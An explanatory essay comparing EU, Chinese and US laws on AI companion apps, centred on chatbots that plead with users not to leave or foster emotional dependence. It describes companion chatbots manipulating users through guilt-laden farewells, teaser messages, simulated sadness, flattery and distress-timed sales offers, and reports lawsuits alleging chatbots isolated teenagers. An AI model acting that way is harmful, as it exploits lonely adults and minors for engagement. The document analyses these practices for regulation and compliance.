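A company whose app stops pleading with departing users can bring the pleas back in its next update unless a law forbids them. Several laws now bear on such pleas, but they differ in what they regulate. The EU's main ban covers manipulation only if it is likely to cause serious harm. China forbids companies to induce emotional dependence at all, and the first American laws on AI companions mostly concern disclosure and suicidal users. The same app can therefore break the law in one country and comply in another.

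| What the law treats as the wrong | Law | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | In force |
| Unfair influence on consumers' decisions | EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force |
| Inducing emotional dependence, or obstructing a user's exit | China's Interim Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 |
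| Hiding that a companion is an AI, or having no plan for suicidal users | California and New York companion laws | In force |
| Simulated emotion and similar features for under-18s | New York's S9051B | Signed on 28 October 2026 |
| Design likely to make minors emotionally dependent | EU KIDS Act | Proposed on 17 September 2026 |
| Deceptive and addictive design | EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on 11 November 2026 |

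The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can still change or reject the two proposals. An assessor should therefore list the proposals' requirements as things to plan for, separately from breaches of current law.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The EU had no law specifically about AI companions in May 2026, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted for the European Parliament's research service. The AI Act's general bans do apply to AI companions. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits harmful manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b) prohibits the harmful exploitation of certain vulnerabilities. The most detailed guide to both is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

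The manipulation ban applies only if a company sells, supplies or uses an AI system that employs a manipulative technique. The technique must distort people's behaviour, and the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

The technique can be subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative". The Commission interprets the last phrase broadly enough that it can include systems that learned to manipulate from their training data, or because human feedback rewarded manipulation, even if nobody planned it. So a company can't defend itself by showing that its engineer, raters and product manager never meant to make anyone feel guilty. It does have a defence if the manipulation was incidental and it had taken suitable precautions. A company that trained its chatbot on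 whether users replied to its goodbyes would find that hard to argue.

The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist, so an open guilt trip like the one Janice's father used could count. The law is broader here than the philosophical account of manipulation as hidden influence.

A technique distorts behaviour in the legal sense only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one they would not otherwise have made. The Commission requires a substantial effect, so the minute or so of extra chat in the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues probably falls short. The case is much stronger if someone who means to sleep at eleven keeps chatting until two, night after night. Authorities normally consider the average member of the group the system targets, but they may consider a particular person when the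 manipulation is personalised.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Its significance depends on how severe, widespread and lasting it is, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. Small effects can add up. The Commission gives two examples of companion apps. The ban is meant for apps like the first, which uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour. The second uses affective computing to make itself more appealing and raises engagement, but it falls outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The two apps could send the same goodbye messages and still be treated differently, because the likely harm differs.

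The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, partly because the penalties are heavy.

### Teenagers, lonely adults and the exploitation ban

Article 5(1)(b) covers only vulnerabilities that result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Everyone under 18 qualifies by age. For these groups, a regulator does not have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, because the law assumes that they are less able to protect themselves. The Commission recommends caution when the risk to children is uncertain, and accepts that a harm adults might tolerate can be unacceptable for a child. One of its examples, close to a companion app, is a system that simulates human emotional responses and so fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long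 they use it.

The exploitation ban gives lonely adults less protection. The European Commission holds that loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation, since anybody may experience it. The ban could therefore cover an app that targets people because they have lost their jobs, but not one that targets them because they are lonely. This is a large gap, because loneliness is the weakness that a companion app is best placed to exploit. The manipulation ban may fill it, because it isn't limited to listed groups, but the regulator must then also prove that the app impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision.

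The law protects older people from having limits that can come with age, such as reduced cognitive capacity, exploited. A lonely but mentally sharp 80-year-old would probably have to rely on the manipulation ban, like any other adult.

The Commission's guidelines also treat it as manipulation when a company secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. A companion app that used a distress detector to time its subscription offers would be doing something very similar. The ban would still apply only if significant harm was likely, and a €10 subscription on its own would hardly show that.

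### Why significant harm is hard to prove

A regulator can act before anyone is harmed, because harm only has to be reasonably likely. But the regulator still needs evidence that it is likely. The best experiments on AI companions measure small effects over short periods, and surveys of heavy users cannot establish cause.

Suppose 5% of an app's heavy users develop a serious problem within six months if the app simply says goodbye, and 6% do if it pleads with them to stay. Among a million heavy users, the pleas would harm 10,000 people. A trial would need more than 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. No regulator or university can run such a trial without the company's cooperation, and the company has little reason to cooperate.

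An individual case is no easier to prove, because the company can point to other causes. The Commission accepts that a provider may be unable to foresee depression caused by events in someone's personal life. A regulator would have to show from the conversations that the app's replies changed what the person did.

The company's own records may be the most useful evidence, because the law considers whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. If the company kept the pleas after an internal survey found that users were losing sleep over them, that would be stronger evidence than another outside survey. This gives companies some reason not to study the harm. However, a company that ignored published research could not rely on its ignorance, because the standard is what it could reasonably have foreseen.

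The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that complying with other laws, such as data protection and online platform laws, can help a company show that it complies with the two bans. This is supporting evidence at most, because a company can have valid consent to store a user's messages and still use them to plead with that user.

For a chatbot's plea that keeps someone talking for another minute, older consumer law looks like the better route. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a regulator has to show that a practice was likely to lead the average consumer to a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. It doesn't have to show significant harm, and EU case law does not require proof that the practice actually led to such a decision. Buying a subscription is a transactional decision. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive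 also includes the decision to keep using a service, for instance by scrolling through a feed, which is not very different from staying in a chat.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

Under China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, making users dependent is itself a violation. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published the measures on 10 April 2026. They apply to services for the public in mainland China that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures are unlikely to reach providers based abroad.

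The Measures exclude customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, so long as the service does not involve ongoing emotional interaction. This exclusion makes sense for a bank's help desk but is harder to apply to a general assistant, which one person may use for spreadsheets and another as a confidant. A provider therefore cannot safely assume that calling its product a work assistant puts it outside the rules.

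Several of the duties match problems that audits of companion apps have found:

- Providers must not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. The first of these amounts to a ban on sycophancy.
- They must not use emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' interests.
- When a user asks to leave, the provider must end the service promptly and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction.
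- If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind them that the content comes from an AI, and tell them how long they have been using it after every two consecutive hours.
- Training on sensitive personal information from users' conversations generally requires their separate consent.

The exit rule is the easiest of these to test. An assessor can say goodbye 300 times and count the replies that try to continue the conversation, without having to prove that anyone became dependent or suffered harm. The ban on excessive catering is much vaguer, and Latham & Watkins' account of the Measures does not define when agreeableness becomes excessive.

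Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members. Those under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services, and providers must put every minor they identify into a special mode with time limits and reminders of reality. When a provider detects a threat to someone's life, it must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

The government changed the rules after consulting on a draft published on 27 December 2025. The draft covered emotional interaction generally, whereas the final rules cover only ongoing emotional interaction and include the list of exclusions. The rules for minors became stricter. Under the draft, a guardian could consent to a minor's use of an emotional companion, but the final ban on virtual partners and relatives has no exception for consent. The rules for older people seem to have become looser. The draft would have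 prohibited services from simulating an elderly user's relatives, while the final duties that Latham & Watkins list are guidance on healthy use, risk warnings and prompt help. The draft also required a human to take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide, which would have been hard for a small company to do at night.

The fines are far smaller than Europe's. The usual maximum is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), rising to about $30,000 when a violation endangers life or health and has harmful consequences. Large companies will worry more that the authorities can order them to stop registering users or to close the service. App stores must also check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before they list it. Providers need this assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

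The Measures combine these protections with political control. They also prohibit content that harms the nation's honour or violates "socialist core values", and providers have to monitor conversations to enforce that. Providers could use the same monitoring to identify suicidal users and dissidents. Another country could adopt the exit rule without the rest of the Measures.

### The EU KIDS Act

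The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. If minors can use an AI companion or general chatbot, Article 14 would require its provider to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

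Some adults would benefit too. As Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, the design duties apply by default unless the provider has established that a user is over 18. A company that did not check ages would have to give everyone the safer version.

A second rule would, by default, stop a chatbot from using what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that memory is part of what makes an AI relationship feel continuous, but that a system with no record of the suicidal thoughts a user disclosed last night could miss vital context the next day. The safety exception is meant to allow for this, but it also leaves a provider free to keep a great deal, since almost anything a distressed teenager says could be relevant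 to their safety.

The memory rule, at least, is easy to check. An assessor can mention a pet's death in one conversation and see whether it comes up in the next.

Providers would also have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although the smallest companies would be exempt from the monitoring. A social network or game with a built-in companion could not switch it on automatically or display it prominently to minors.

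### Testing for likely dependence

It is much harder to show that a design is "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells them it missed them and promises always to be there. Each message looks harmless alone, so a test that judges replies one at a time would pass them all, but over months they may together lead the child to rely on the companion instead of people.

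Dependence also takes longer to develop than most companies' tests last. Companies can use simulated users to see what a chatbot writes in the hundredth conversation, but simulated users cannot become dependent. Testing for dependence would therefore require real teenagers, and it would be wrong to give them a product to find out whether it harms them.

A small pilot also would not settle whether a design makes users dependent. If the design made 2% of teenagers dependent within six months, a six-month pilot with 100 teenagers would have a 13% chance of finding no cases. If the pilot found two cases, the company could reply that those two teenagers would have become dependent on any chatbot.

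The word "likely" is also hard to apply. A design that makes 2% of a million teenagers dependent harms 20,000 of them, yet is unlikely to harm any particular one. If regulators apply the word to the average user, the rule will miss most of the harm. If they ask whether some users are likely to become dependent, the rule could cover nearly every friendly chatbot. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The EU's lawmakers could remove much of this doubt by stating which users count and what share of them must be affected.

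Until they do, a provider can combine two kinds of evidence. Before release, it can count behaviours that plausibly promote dependence, such as pleading with users not to leave, claiming to suffer when they are away, and discouraging contact with friends. After release, it can randomly give some users a gentler version and compare signs of dependence, such as lost sleep, between the two groups to see whether the original design was making them worse. This experiment is easier to justify than an ordinary one on teenagers because it only changes the product in a safer direction.

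Roeingh notes that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, even though training can produce such behaviour unintentionally. This omission matters less if regulators judge the resulting behaviour strictly. A company that trains on teenagers' replies to goodbyes would then have to remove the chatbot's pleas to stay after training, but simulations by Williams and colleagues suggest that such repairs often fail.

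### Criticism of the KIDS Act from both sides

Some critics find the proposal too weak on AI companions. The Act would generally bar children under 13 from opening social media accounts, but it sets no minimum age for AI companions and relies on parental tools. Galissaire argues that such a difference should rest on evidence, and doubts that parents can take on this much responsibility. In the French survey that Galissaire describes, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds used general AI chatbots at least weekly, while parents' answers put the figure at 26%. Only 32% of parents felt well enough supported to guide their children's use. Half of the teenagers who regularly used AI companions reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all teenagers, but this may be because unhappier teenagers turned to companions more often.

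Others think the proposal goes too far or duplicates existing law. According to LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, warned that large stores of data about children's ages, identities and guardians would attract criminals, and that overlapping laws would weaken protection. Agustín Reyna, who directs the European Consumer Organisation, partly agreed about age checks, saying that age verification was no "silver bullet" and raised serious privacy concerns.

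Both objections to age checks are reasonable, but neither applies to the rule on emotional dependence. A company could comply with that rule without knowing anyone's age by giving every user a chatbot that doesn't plead.

Enforcement could be another weakness. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that the Act reverses the burden of proof, so platforms must show they are safe. According to LaCasse, this duty falls on the very large platforms, along with independent audits and fines of up to 6% of global revenue. A companion app with a few hundred thousand users might never face such an audit. National authorities and the Commission would supervise companions through the AI Act's system, so the rule's strength would depend on how much those authorities know about chatbots.

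### The Digital Fairness Act

Adults would gain more from the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every EU country, and add nearly twenty duties for digital products. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the switch to a regulation would let the Commission investigate the most widespread infringements itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

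Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU already has a similar rule for online platforms that excludes practices covered by consumer and data protection law. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. It would come with a blacklist of designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation.

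Article 10 is far better suited to goodbye messages than the AI Act, because a regulator would not have to prove significant harm. However, companies could dispute what counts as an interface. A button that hides the way out plainly does, but a company might claim that a sentence its chatbot generates is content, not interface design. That would be a poor reason to treat them differently, since people operate a companion app by talking to it. Lawmakers could prevent the argument by adding pressure on users who try to leave to the blacklist.

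The proposal also rewords the test for vulnerable consumers, which would cover a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent bereavement could well qualify, and severe loneliness might too, though the AI Act's ban on exploitation covers neither.

#### An off switch for addictive features

The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Article 9 of the KIDS Act covers minors on social media and video platforms, and its examples include autoplay, endless feeds, notifications that pull users back, and rewards that users lose if they stay away. The Digital Fairness Act would extend protection to adults, partly through an off switch for addictive features.

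An off switch works well for features that are separate from the product, such as autoplay. A companion chatbot's needy tone is harder to switch off because it affects everything the chatbot writes. A company could still offer a setting such as "Don't ask me to stay", and an assessor could test it by comparing how the chatbot replies to a goodbye with the setting on and off.

The main weakness is that users have to find the switch and want to use it. Those who already intend to cut down may use it, but those who have come to believe that their companion needs them may feel that switching off its pleas would be cruel. The default setting matters far more for this second group.

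Existing law applies to some addictive design. Galissaire notes that in early 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommender system breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The finding is not final, and TikTok can contest it.

#### The advertising ban that the Commission left out

When the Commission assessed options for the Digital Fairness Act, it preferred one that included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The proposal is narrower, as Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if it uses specially protected data, such as data about health or sexuality.

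Suppose a companion app puts a 40-year-old into "segment 14", whose members chat late at night and reply to almost every goodbye, and advertises its premium plan to that segment at one in the morning. Article 12 would probably not apply, because the user is an adult and the segment is not obviously health data. It probably would apply if the app had labelled the same person "depressed". Whether the omitted ban applied would have depended on what the company was exploiting, whatever it called the segment.

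Article 13 has a similar limit. It would prohibit personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm when the trader knows that a consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to check this. That protects privacy, but a company could also avoid the ban by deliberately not finding out.

In *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief that predates the proposal, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argued for strong rules because manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models built on engagement. The narrower advertising ban falls short of that. Companies, however, can fairly complain about the timetable, because the rules would apply twelve months after the law enters into force. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this is short for a law that would require businesses across the internet to redesign their interfaces,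 and there is also likely to be a dispute over whether the Commission should be able to extend the blacklist by itself. There is a good case for that power for chatbots, since a developer can change a manipulative tactic in a week and legislators may need years to respond.

### Companion laws in the United States

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that the laws mostly address disclosure, minors, crisis protocols and chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. The laws differ considerably in which products they cover.

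New York's first law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human, repeat this at least every three hours in a long conversation, and have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide protocol, as well as a disclosure that the companion is an AI wherever a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

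An early version of the California bill would also have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more engagement, but legislators removed this requirement. The remaining duties are useful, but an app can meet all of them and still send a pleading message to every user who says goodnight. Disclosure is unlikely to solve the problem, since it did not weaken the effect of flattery in experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

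New York has since gone further for children. S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, restricts twelve categories of companion features for users under 18. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that these include simulated emotions, flattery and the use of something a child confided the day before. The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users cast them aside, much like the plea in the farewell audit. The law's definition can cover general assistants, and every user gets the child's version until the company establishes that they are an adult. An assessor should confirm the law's effective date before treating it as binding.

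In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills and warns that a patchwork of state laws complicates compliance without protecting children. Ambrose would rather see transparency, parental controls and narrow safeguards against documented harms than age verification and blanket bans. The concern about a patchwork is sound, since a company might need a different reminder schedule in every state. But a rule against chatbots pleading with a child who wants to leave is also a narrow safeguard, and it doesn't cut anyone off from a useful tool.

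### The federal inquiry and two lawsuits

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to supply information about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, approve characters, and measure harm to children. It used a power that allows it to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing. An assessor can still use the questions as a list of records that a well-run company should have.

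The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices under its general powers. To prove a practice unfair, it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. This is difficult to prove in much the same way as a breach of the AI Act.

Two lawsuits have shaped the American debate. Both concern teenagers who died by suicide, and the claims below are the families' allegations.

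Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human and to keep children attached, and that her son had become dependent on a character he had romantic and sexual conversations with. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026, before any trial, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

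Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to rely on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods, and that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI denies responsibility. Its November 2025 response argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use. The case was still awaiting trial at the start of 2026, so an assessor relying on it should check the docket for later rulings.

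The judge in Garcia's case allowed claims that treated the app as a defective product, which matters for product design even without a verdict. If other courts agree, a company's choice of training target and its staff's internal messages about that choice could become evidence in a trial. That could deter companies more than a disclosure law would, although a lawsuit helps only after somebody has been hurt.

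### One app under three regimes

Suppose a companion app replies "Please don't leave, I need you!" when users say goodnight, but only if their earlier messages suggest they are lonely. It does this to a 35-year-old and to a 15-year-old. The app tells everyone that it is an AI, refers suicidal users to a helpline and suggests a break every two hours. After the plea, people stay for 42 seconds on average, compared with 16 after a plain goodbye. Nobody has measured its long-term effects. A local company offers the app in the EU, in China and in the United States.

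The table gives the likely result for the plea itself.

| Law | Lonely 35-year-old | Lonely 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Probably no provable breach without evidence of significant harm | Easier to prove, but significant harm must still be likely |
| EU consumer law (in force) | Arguable breach | Stronger case, because of the user's age |
| China's Interim Measures (in force) | Breach of the exit rule | Breach of the exit rule |
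| California's SB 243 (in force) | No breach | No breach |
| New York's first companion law (in force) | No breach | No breach |
| New York's S9051B (signed) | Outside the law once the company establishes the user's age | Probably a breach once the law applies |
| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | Outside the proposal once the company establishes the user's age | Probably a breach |
| EU Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Probably a breach of Article 10 | Probably a breach of Article 10 |

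The results differ most for the adult. In China, a transcript of the goodbye would be enough to show a breach. In the EU, the same transcript would show only that the app used the technique, and a regulator using the AI Act would still need evidence about behaviour and harm. In California, the transcript would not help prove a breach, because the app has made its disclosures.

Different facts would change some of these results. If the company ran a six-month trial, found that the plea made lonely adults lose sleep and stop seeing friends, and kept it anyway, the AI Act's manipulation ban would probably apply, with its much larger fines. If the 15-year-old's companion were a virtual boyfriend, the Chinese provider would be breaking the law even without the plea. In California, neither change would make the plea a breach of SB 243, though both could strengthen a private lawsuit.

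The company might also replace the plea with "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." De Freitas and colleagues found that this teaser kept people for 98 seconds and annoyed them less. It expresses no sadness, so it might escape New York's restriction on simulated emotion, and it is harder to describe as simulating a relationship under the KIDS Act. Under the Digital Fairness Act, the outcome would depend on whether a regulator saw it as manipulation or ordinary conversation. China's exit rule would still cover it, because that rule applies to continuing the interaction after the user has asked to leave, whatever emotion the message expresses. A company that wants one version for every market can send a plain goodbye, though it would lose about 80 seconds of chat.
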